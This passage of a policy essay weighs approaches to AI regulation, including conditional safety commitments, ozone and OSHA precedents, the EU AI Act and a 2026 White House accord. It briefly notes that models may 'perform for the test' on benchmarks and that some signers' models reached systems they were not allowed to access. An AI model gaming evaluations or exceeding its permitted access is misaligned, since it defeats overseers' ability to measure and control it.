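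This satisfies Brooks better than most AI laws do, because it specifies a company, a model, a change in conduct and a reason to expect the change to make people safer. It also meets Musk's demand for action before harm, because Anthropic acted before anyone had built a weapon with its model. And it partly answers Ducey, who wanted governors to understand what they were regulating before they acted, because the burdensome part takes effect only after a test. Conditional rules therefore make it look much less necessary to choose between Brooks and Musk.

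However, the trigger is less precise than it seems. Anthropic had to decide what "significantly" meant, and it also wrote the test, ran it and judged the result.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise

A company can also rewrite its commitment. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained its triggers, Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough in time. In the third version, published in February 2026, it removed the promise to pause alone.

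In the new policy, Anthropic gave competition as a reason. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also said that a single company probably could not provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable governments. And it had found that tests often failed to show whether a model was dangerous or safe. It now promises regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals, and it separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

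These are serious reasons, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and it gave up the promise as its models were getting closer to the abilities that might have made it stop. People can't rely much on a commitment that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep.

SB 53 was already in force by then. It prevents a large developer from quietly ignoring its own framework. The developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but it can still make the change. A legislature could remedy this by setting the most important triggers itself, using voluntary commitments as drafts.

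The law would then need a real consequence. OpenAI's June proposal required government testing before release. But Khan notes that the evaluator, unlike the government under Amodei's plan, could not block a model, and that a company could go ahead with the release if the evaluator missed its deadline.

### When the tests miss the danger

A trigger works only if a test detects the ability in time. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability scores 100 on some test, a company sets its trigger at 60, and the safeguards take six months to build. If models improve by 5 points a month, the company has eight months, which is enough. If they improve by 20 points a month, it has only two. If one model scores 55 and the next scores 105, the company gets no warning.

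AI models sometimes improve suddenly. *Mapping AI Policy* describes OpenAI's o1 as a sudden and significant leap in mathematics, where earlier models had been notoriously weak.

Companies can reduce this problem by setting a lower warning threshold. Google, for example, uses an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed it in 2025, the company said a version released in the next few months might reach the critical level. Anthropic did something similar when it added safeguards because it couldn't rule out the danger. A lower threshold will cause more false alarms, but a few months of unnecessary filters are much easier to reverse than the theft or publication of a model.

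Setting a lower threshold for action doesn't help if the test score is wrong. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI oversight relies on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test". Khan finds no agreed way to measure the danger from loss of control or from AI that improves itself. An if-then commitment is therefore easiest to write for weapons and hacking, where testers know roughly what they are looking for, and hardest for the risk that most worried Musk.

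### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put much less weight on predicting what a model can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will probably change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adapt their work to new tools. They also distrust estimates of the risk, so they want governments to prefer measures that would help in many possible futures and avoid drastic ones that make sense only if superintelligent AI is close.

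They call their approach *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When somebody asks a model to write a friendly email from a bank, the model can't easily detect whether that person works there. But an email provider can filter out scams, and the bank can hold a suspicious payment for a day. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying a dangerous sequence, whether or not the buyer used AI. *Mapping AI Policy* calls such measures arming the sheep, or more exactly giving them armour, as opposed to defanging the wolves.

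These defences have the advantage of working against people who use an old model, a foreign one or no AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies could make society more fragile, because a flaw in one company's model would then affect almost everyone.

However, resilience requires predictions too. A government with $1 billion to spend can't sensibly choose between securing hospital computers and stockpiling vaccines without some idea of whether a cyberattack or a biological attack is more likely. Some harms, such as a stolen payment that a bank can refund, are also much easier to absorb than deaths in a pandemic.

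Their forecast that AI will spread slowly also counts against them in one respect. It may be right about hospitals and water companies, which often run old software and have few security staff. But a criminal group can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while the hospital it attacks may need years to replace its computers.

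## Whether general duties and framework treaties have worked outside AI

Governments passed broad duties and signed broad treaties long before AI, so there is some evidence on what these texts achieve before anyone fills in the details. A general text might change behavior immediately, or it might lead to specific obligations soon enough to matter. The ozone treaties, which supporters mention most often, were a success, but the vague first treaty deserves only part of the credit.

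### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, which protects people from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

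The United States responded with a specific rule, a 1978 ban on CFCs in most spray cans. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers already had cheap alternatives. But the ban didn't cover refrigerators, foam or solvents, and world production of CFCs was rising again by the mid-1980s.

Governments decided in 1981, through the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), to draft a framework agreement, but they could not agree on cuts to CFCs. The timeline in *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances* shows that Europe rejected a control plan from the Toronto Group, which included Canada, the Nordic countries and the United States. Each side proposed roughly what would cost it least. The group wanted other countries to ban CFC sprays, as several of its members had already done, while the Europeans, whose companies had plenty of spare production capacity,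 preferred to cap capacity.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 did not require any cuts in production. Under UNEP's *Article 2*, members had to take "appropriate measures" against harm from activities that "modify or are likely to modify the ozone layer". IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* calls the convention a dramatic step forward but reports that its lack of controls disappointed many people.

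The members did accept some more definite duties to cooperate on research, share information and work towards later protocols. They also promised to control harmful activities "should it be found" that these damaged the ozone layer or were likely to. This was an if-then commitment, although it didn't specify how much evidence would be enough or how large the cuts would be. The conference also asked UNEP to keep the negotiations going and, if possible, to hold another conference in 1987 to adopt a protocol.

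In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. Capital Chemist says the levels were much lower than anyone had predicted. In September 1987, two and a half years after the Vienna Convention, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1998. The United Nations handbook on the protocol lists further changes to it in London in 1990, Nairobi in 1991 and Copenhagen in 1992. By 1992, rich countries had agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996.

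Members have since phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals that the protocol controls. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### How much the Vienna Convention contributed

The Vienna Convention can't have worked through its legal force, because it had not yet taken effect when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol. It took effect on 22 September 1988, a year after governments signed the protocol, according to LegaCarta's *Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

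The Vienna Convention's main contribution was probably to get the talks started. When governments learned of the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, they already had negotiators who knew the subject and one another, and a target date for a protocol. The convention had taken about four years from the decision to draft it. If governments had started from nothing in May 1985, they would probably have needed longer than two and a half years to agree on the Montreal Protocol, though nobody can say how much longer.

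The ozone hole made the problem look urgent, but scientists had not yet established what caused the hole when governments signed the protocol. Much stronger evidence that CFCs caused it came out in the following months, so that evidence better explains why governments turned the planned halving into a ban than why they agreed to the halving.

Substitutes mattered at least as much, because a ban is much easier to agree on when the biggest producer expects to make money from it. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, identified a replacement called HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international regulation offered DuPont a better market for other chemicals. Falkner (2005) adds in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that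 DuPont and the British company ICI helped to shape governments' negotiating positions.

But the substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont looked for them after Molina and Rowland's warning, and cut back the research in the early 1980s when the pressure eased. Maxwell and Briscoe also consider the threat of new American rules important. That threat came from a general duty Congress created in 1977, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health by affecting the stratosphere. The agency did little with this power after the spray-can ban, so an environmental group sued in 1984. The agency then had to agree to a deadline for deciding on further controls.

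This clause may be better evidence for general duties than the famous convention. It didn't mention any chemical or percentage, but it gave American companies a reason to want a treaty. If they were going to face cuts anyway, they wanted their foreign rivals to face them too. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) similarly argues that the protocol extended to the world a level of protection that the United States already enforced.

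In the ozone case, a precise national rule came seven years before the general treaty, so governments did not simply agree on an aim first and work out the details later.

### Climate change

In 1992 governments tried a similar approach to climate change. Members of the UN climate convention agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The convention did not define that level. Rich countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade, but the target was not binding.

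The first binding targets came five and a half years later, in the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. So binding limits first applied 16 years after the general text.

The Kyoto Protocol was as specific as Brooks could have wanted, with a percentage target for emissions and a date for each developed country. Nearly all the countries that stayed in it complied, though some bought credits from others, and emissions in Eastern Europe had already collapsed along with its industry. But the targets covered too few of the world's emissions, because the United States never ratified the treaty and China and other developing countries had no targets.

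Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015 because each could set its own climate target. Members must submit targets and report their progress, but they face no penalty for missing them. The United States has now left the agreement twice.

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. But UN forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen from more than 3°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement to about 2.8°C under the policies in place in 2025. Much of this fall is due to cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. Governments subsidised these partly because of their climate commitments, so it is hard to say how much the treaties contributed.

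ADST, which records the memories of American diplomats, suggests that the ozone talks went better than the climate talks partly because they involved industry representatives. It draws on an interview with Robert Reinstein, who led the American side in both. Industry involvement is not very convincing as the main explanation, because oil and coal companies lobbied hard over climate whether or not they took part in the talks. DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, but a coal company had nothing comparable to sell instead of coal. CFCs also came from a few producers, while almost every business in the world depended on fossil fuels in 1992.

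The two treaties also have different procedures for adding details. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, and the change binds every party without further ratification. Climate negotiators never agreed on voting rules, so they need consensus, and a few reluctant governments can delay the rest.

Courts can sometimes derive a precise obligation from a general duty. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court relied on general human rights duties, and used climate agreements and climate science to work out what they required. But the ruling came 27 years after the UN climate convention was signed, and the order bound only one small country.

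### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 imposes a broad ban rather than setting an aim for later talks. Its members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention sensibly has no list of forbidden germs, because a list drawn up in 1972 would have left out organisms that scientists learned to engineer later.

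The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed in 1992.

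Governments signed the convention more than half a century ago, and it has never had inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats.

More detailed wording would not have stopped Biopreparat from making anthrax by the tonne. The ban already specified who had to stop doing what, as Brooks demands, and Biopreparat's managers were not acting out of doubt about whether "peaceful purposes" covered their work. The Soviet government broke the ban because it expected to get away with it.

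The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a useful comparison because its ban is similarly broad, but it also has inspectors and long annexes on what they may examine. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspections do not catch everything, though, and Syria hid part of its arsenal after joining. The Cold War had also ended by 1993, so governments were more willing to let foreign inspectors into their factories. Even so, the comparison suggests that the ability to check compliance mattered more than the precision of the ban.

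The effect of the Biological Weapons Convention is difficult to measure. No government now openly claims to have such weapons, and a government that wanted them would have to work in secret, which makes a programme harder to run. But the United States gave up its programme in 1969, three years before the treaty, so the treaty can't be the reason for the clearest case of disarmament.

### A general duty at work

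Treaties are a poor guide to domestic law in one important respect, because no world government can fine a country. The American Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is closer to what people propose for AI. Its *general duty clause* requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that cause or are likely to cause death or serious injury. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the clause, which Congress meant to protect workers in situations that no specific rule covered yet.

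To show that an employer broke the clause, OSHA has to prove four things:

- something in the workplace put an employee in danger
- the employer or its industry recognised the danger
- the danger had caused death or serious injury, or was likely to
- there was a feasible way to remove or substantially reduce it.

These tests make the clause fairer to employers, but they also limit its use against new dangers. OSHA cannot use the clause against a hazard that neither the company nor its industry has recognised, even if an outside scientist has recognised it.

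In the best-known case, a killer whale called Tilikum pulled Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld's park in Orlando, into the pool during a show on 24 February 2010, and she drowned. She had been lying on a platform just under the water, and the whale was supposed to copy her by rolling over. OSHA had no rule about killer whales, so it used the general duty clause to demand physical barriers or a minimum distance between trainers and whales during shows.

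SeaWorld argued that its training made the work safe enough and that the clause had not given it fair notice. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014). The evidence against SeaWorld included its own incident reports, which described whales biting trainers and pulling them into the water, and its existing special precautions for Tilikum, who had killed a trainer in 1991. SeaWorld had also shown that a barrier was feasible by using distance and barriers with Tilikum after Brancheau's death. The order to change the shows mattered much more than the fine, which was $7,000, a tenth of what OSHA had proposed.

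The case shows that a general duty can produce a precise requirement for a danger that no rule writer would have thought of. But the clause had been in force for almost 40 years when Brancheau died. In 2007 California's safety agency examined an attack at SeaWorld's San Diego park and warned that nobody could guarantee trainers' safety in the water, but it did not penalise the company. SeaWorld took its trainers out of the water after the death in 2010, before the court ruled, so the clause mainly stopped the company from going back to its old shows.

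Employers may respond to such cases by keeping fewer records, just as AI companies may avoid writing dangers down for fear of lawsuits. A legislature that adopts a general duty can reduce this problem by requiring the records.

### Kavanaugh's objection

Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He was less worried about vague wording than about who gets to decide how much risk is too much. Football players and racing drivers also accept serious danger, he wrote, and OSHA had said it would not ban tackling or impose a speed limit on races. He saw no good reason to treat whale trainers differently. He thought Congress could not have meant to let the Labor Department remake sports and entertainment through such vague words.

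The majority replied that SeaWorld could continue its shows from a safer distance, and that nobody had properly raised the comparison with football before the case reached the court. That reply is reasonable for SeaWorld, but it leaves open how far an agency can extend a general duty.

In July 2025 OSHA sided with Kavanaugh. Its *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) proposed to stop applying the clause to dangers inseparable from a professional activity or performance. The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* objected that Kavanaugh's real disagreement was about policy rather than law. Whoever is right, an agency can narrow a general duty without Congress amending the statute.

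OSHA also cited recent Supreme Court decisions that require clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. This requirement could be a serious obstacle to a general duty on AI. If an American agency used such a duty to block a model worth billions of dollars, the developer would probably argue that Congress had never clearly given the agency that power.

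### When "too hot" has no number

On 1 August 2012, a 60-year-old temporary worker, whom the records call MR, started a job replacing the roof of a bank in Miamisburg, Ohio. He was wearing black clothes, and his previous job had been in an air-conditioned printing plant. Shortly before noon, with the air temperature at about 82°F (28°C), he collapsed with a body temperature of 105.4°F (40.8°C). He died three weeks later.

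OSHA cited MR's employer, A.H. Sturgill Roofing, for exposing its crew to "excessive heat", and a judge agreed. In February 2019, more than six years after MR collapsed, the independent Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission threw out the citation by two votes to one in *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc*. The majority found that OSHA had failed to prove there was a hazard. On the National Weather Service's chart, the heat had reached only the lowest warning level, "caution", and for only two of the crew's five hours. The chart's warnings concern "prolonged exposure" or strenuous work, and nobody could say whether two hours counted as prolonged. OSHA's medical expert added 7.5°F for the sunshine but didn't explain why he chose that figure.

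OSHA also failed to show what else the company should have done. Sturgill had given MR the lightest job and offered water, shade and extra breaks. OSHA argued that MR should have spent less time in the heat but never said how much less. Cynthia Attwood, the dissenting commissioner, pointed to OSHA's published advice, under which a new worker starts at 50% of the normal workload and builds up to 100% by the fifth day. She also doubted that a temporary worker on his first day would dare to ask for extra breaks. Her view of conditions on the roof seems the more realistic one, but the advice she quoted was not a binding rule.

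In a footnote to *A.H. Sturgill Roofing Inc* (2019), the majority wrote that the case illustrated "the difficulty in addressing this issue in the absence of an OSHA standard". OSHA calls its specific rules "standards", so the commissioners were asking for a rule about heat. They also complained that the general duty clause, originally a stopgap until specific rules arrived, had become a "gotcha" that left employers confused.

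A general duty seems to work better for dangers that are either present or absent than for dangers that increase gradually. A trainer is either within a whale's reach or not, so a court can order a barrier without much calculation. Heat becomes dangerous gradually, and its effects depend on humidity, effort, clothing and the worker's health. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and a court considering one man's death is badly placed to do so.

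The clause could still be used against heat after the decision. Business Insurance's *OSHA use of general duty clause in citations troubles commissioners* reported experts' view that the decision depended on very specific facts. OSHA launched a programme of heat inspections in 2022, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the programme led to 60 citations under the clause and 1,392 letters warning employers about hazards. The letters carry no penalty, but an employer that has received one would find it hard to claim later that it had not recognised the danger.

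### Waiting for the heat rule

Congress expected OSHA to replace the general duty with specific rules as the agency learned about dangers, but OSHA still has no specific rule for heat. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for employers, notes that OSHA rejected a petition for a heat rule in 2012, the year MR died, and published advice about "water, rest, shade" instead. OSHA formally began work on a rule in October 2021 and proposed one in August 2024. In the proposal, OSHA counted 1,042 deaths from heat at work between 1992 and 2022 and said that a specific rule would make employers' obligations clearer than the general duty does.

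OSHA's heat stress rule was still unfinished in October 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (2026). A bill that would forbid OSHA to finish it, or to adopt anything substantially similar, had passed a House committee in July. Johnson (2026), in *New Regulatory Agenda Updates OSHA Standards Action*, reported that the government planned to issue a supplementary proposal by December and take final action in 2027. Even if it keeps to that schedule, final action will come 57 years after Congress created the general duty.

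There is also good reason to keep a general duty after specific rules exist, because those rules can be repealed. In November 2000 OSHA adopted a detailed rule on injuries from lifting and repetitive movements. Congress repealed it four months later and barred OSHA from issuing a similar rule without new legislation. OSHA could still use the general duty clause for these injuries.

In 2005, without waiting for OSHA, California adopted a rule on outdoor heat that required employers to provide water, shade and training. The economist R. Jisung Park and his colleagues found that the effect of hot days on workplace injuries in California fell by roughly 30% after that year. Other changes may explain part of the fall, but nobody has comparable evidence that the federal clause reduced injuries from heat.

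The effect of a general duty can also depend on who has to prove what. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and an employer facing prosecution has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Under such a law, Sturgill would have had to explain why it could not bring new workers into the heat gradually. The safety cases that Schuett and his colleagues recommend for AI also put the burden of proof on the company.

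### What separates the successes from the failures

Three conditions fit these cases best.

| Case | Could outsiders check and impose a cost? | Was there an affordable way to comply? | Could somebody add details quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, from 1987 | Yes, through reports and limits on trade | Increasingly | Yes, by a two-thirds vote |
| Climate | They could check, but imposed little cost | Not in 1992 | No, because of consensus |
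| Biological weapons | No | Yes, by not making them | No, because of consensus |
| SeaWorld | Yes | Yes | Yes, in OSHA's citation |
| Heat at work | Yes | Mostly | Not at federal level |

The successes in the table meet all three conditions, and each failure lacks at least one. But three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and there are only five cases, so the table can't show whether all three are necessary or whether one matters most. Anyone who already knows how the cases ended can also choose conditions that fit. The cases are not a fair sample either, since people write about the ozone treaties because they worked and about SeaWorld because it went to court. The sample leaves out employers that quietly fixed a machine to comply with the general duty clause, because they left no record.

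Comparisons between similar laws are somewhat stronger evidence. Two broad weapons bans, only one of which had inspectors, had very different results. California seems to have reduced injuries with a heat rule while OSHA was still relying on its general duty clause. These comparisons support giving regulators access for inspections and the power to write detailed rules quickly, although other differences could explain part of each result.

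The Vienna Convention on ozone did not name the conduct it was meant to change, yet it probably led governments to agree the Montreal Protocol sooner. This shows that a text can be useful without naming the conduct it changes. It is much weaker evidence that details will follow whenever governments agree on an aim, because governments had the same hope for the climate convention and their emissions kept rising for decades.

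## What general AI commitments and laws have changed

The ozone treaties and OSHA's general duty clause suggest what to look for in a broad text on AI: whether outsiders can check compliance and penalize breaches, whether companies can afford to comply, and whether somebody can add details quickly. Such texts now include the promises American companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2026, and a European Union law that left many of its duties to be explained in later documents.

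### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to President Biden's administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the promises, which were to:

- test models for dangers, with help from outside experts
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
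- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise sound and images made by AI
- publish reports on what new models can and can't do
- do research on AI's risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

These were statements of intent, with no penalties and little indication of how much was enough. For example, the companies promised *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but a company could spend an afternoon or three months on it. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any already released, so a company that never beat GPT-4 had much less to do. The September version instead compared a new model with the company's own best one.

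The White House called the promises "only a first step" and wrote that AI would require new laws and enforcement. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covered the same issues. Biden issued an executive order three months later, but its reporting requirements ended when Trump revoked it. The promises remained in place after that, and no federal law replaced them.

### Scoring the companies

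Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight promises, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting employees who might steal a model. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The whole team then settled their disagreements.

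The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI sound and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Reports on new models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering safety teams |
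| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with the government |
| Testing for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| AI for society's problems | 35% | Nobody earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting weights | 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

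The average for protecting weights is 17% in the abstract but 23% in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which the text lists among the companies with zero but which has all three points in the detailed scores. Either figure is the lowest average of the eight.

The scores in this study are better evidence of how open companies are than of how they behave, because a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. A firm with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score the same as a firm with no security.

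The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, and Wang and colleagues name the promises' ambiguous wording as a core reason. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse there. If two careful researchers can't agree whether a company has kept a promise, a journalist or a customer has little chance of holding the company to it.

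### Did the promises change anything?

The scores can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. Suppose one company met 24 of the 30 conditions before and after signing, while another went from 3 to 12. The first would score 80% and the second 40%, although only the second had changed. Even the second might have changed for another reason, such as pressure from customers.

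Some results suggest that the promises mostly described what companies already did. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the promises better. The easiest point to earn was for describing what a model can do, which any company selling a model would do anyway.

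Two changes are more likely to have resulted from the companies' promises. The companies had promised to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and within a week Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. They had probably planned it already, but the talks with the White House may have hurried them. Later OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's new AI Safety Institute examine their models. They can't have been doing this before they made the promises, because the institute did not exist then. But Biden's executive order and an international summit came between the promises and these agreements, so the agreements can't be credited to the promises alone.

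A better study would have scored the companies at the start and compared them with similar ones that never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest an easier step that nobody had asked companies to take, which is to report after about six months what they have done to meet each promise.

### Europe's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties start in stages, beginning with a few bans in February 2025. One ban is about as explicit as Brooks could want. It forbids companies to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures of faces from the internet.

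Duties on companies that provide general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and some are very broad. A company whose model poses systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, maintain "adequate" cybersecurity and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The law left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. They were supposed to finish by May 2025 but published the final *Code of Practice* (2025) on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties applied.

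The code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. A company has two days to make its first report if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to somebody's health. Signers must also examine four dangers in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. They have to write a safety framework, give the AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, let outside evaluators test it.

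The drafters set a deadline for companies to report a death, but they left each company to decide how much risk from its model is acceptable. The company has to justify that choice to the AI Office.

Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the law, while the others have to convince the AI Office by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The law still applies to all of them, which is the main difference from the promises of 2023.

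The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, far more than the penalties in California's SB 53. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

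Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers. But companies had been preparing documents under the code for a year before anyone could fine them. Supporters of general duties would predict this, though several of the largest companies already had safety frameworks, and some of this work would have happened without the law.

### The duties that Europe postponed

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have gone much worse. They cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI that keeps products such as lifts and medical devices safe. A company that makes such a system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, let people oversee it and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can't tell from this whether the software is allowed to wrongly reject one good candidate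 in 20 or only one in 200.

Technical standards were supposed to help with such questions. If a company followed the official ones, regulators would presume that it complied. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to have them ready by April 2025. They missed that deadline by a long way. The Commission then missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

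Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission argued that companies needed the technical standards first, and proposed delaying the duties until a few months after the standards were ready. The proposal also set a final start date in case the standards were never ready, but the legislators preferred fixed dates. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. Companies now have until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

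It was legally possible to start on time without the technical standards. A company could have worked out for itself how to manage the risks, as employers do under OSHA's general duty clause, and a regulator could have judged the result. But the company might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared.

Companies also had other reasons to want a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause and complained that EU rules were unclear and overlapping. The missing technical standards were a real problem, but they also gave people who disliked the law their most respectable argument for delaying it.

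In this case, the lack of details stopped the duty from applying at all, whereas Schuett and his colleagues expect details to make a general duty clearer over time. This should worry people who want the duty first and the details later. By contrast, the specific bans took effect on time in February 2025, even though the Commission published its guidelines on them two days late.

The code for general-purpose models probably arrived in time because a small group of chairs could decide what went into it. The bodies that write technical standards need broad agreement among industry and national committees, and their standards had to cover uses as different as lifts and loans. Legislators can also plan for delays, as they did in the AI Act by letting the Commission write its own specifications if the technical standards were late. The Commission asked for more time instead.

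### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Musk, who signed for xAI, had asked governors in 2017 for a regulator that could make companies pause. But the accord creates no regulator and no legally enforceable requirements, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026).

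Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases most of the text. It sets out four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as it should, during training and after release. They cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and should stop the model from hacking into other systems.
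2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The part about hacking was a response to recent disclosures by three of the signers that their models had reached systems they weren't supposed to. The rest is more familiar, since the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

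The accord's wording is weaker than some of the news coverage implied. It states that companies "should" establish the four layers, not that they "must" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The final sentence is firmer, with the signers stating that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not any law requires it. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

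The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may still be able to enforce it, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. But the FTC would have to show that the promise misled customers about something that mattered to them. A company could reply that it had only described what companies should do, though the final sentence would make that defence harder.

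### Operating as intended

Pichai, Google's chief executive, compared the four layers to the controls that large corporations apply to their finances. The two are similar, but American financial controls have the force of law. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison, and a public board inspects the auditors. Auditors also have detailed accounting rules to check a company's books against.

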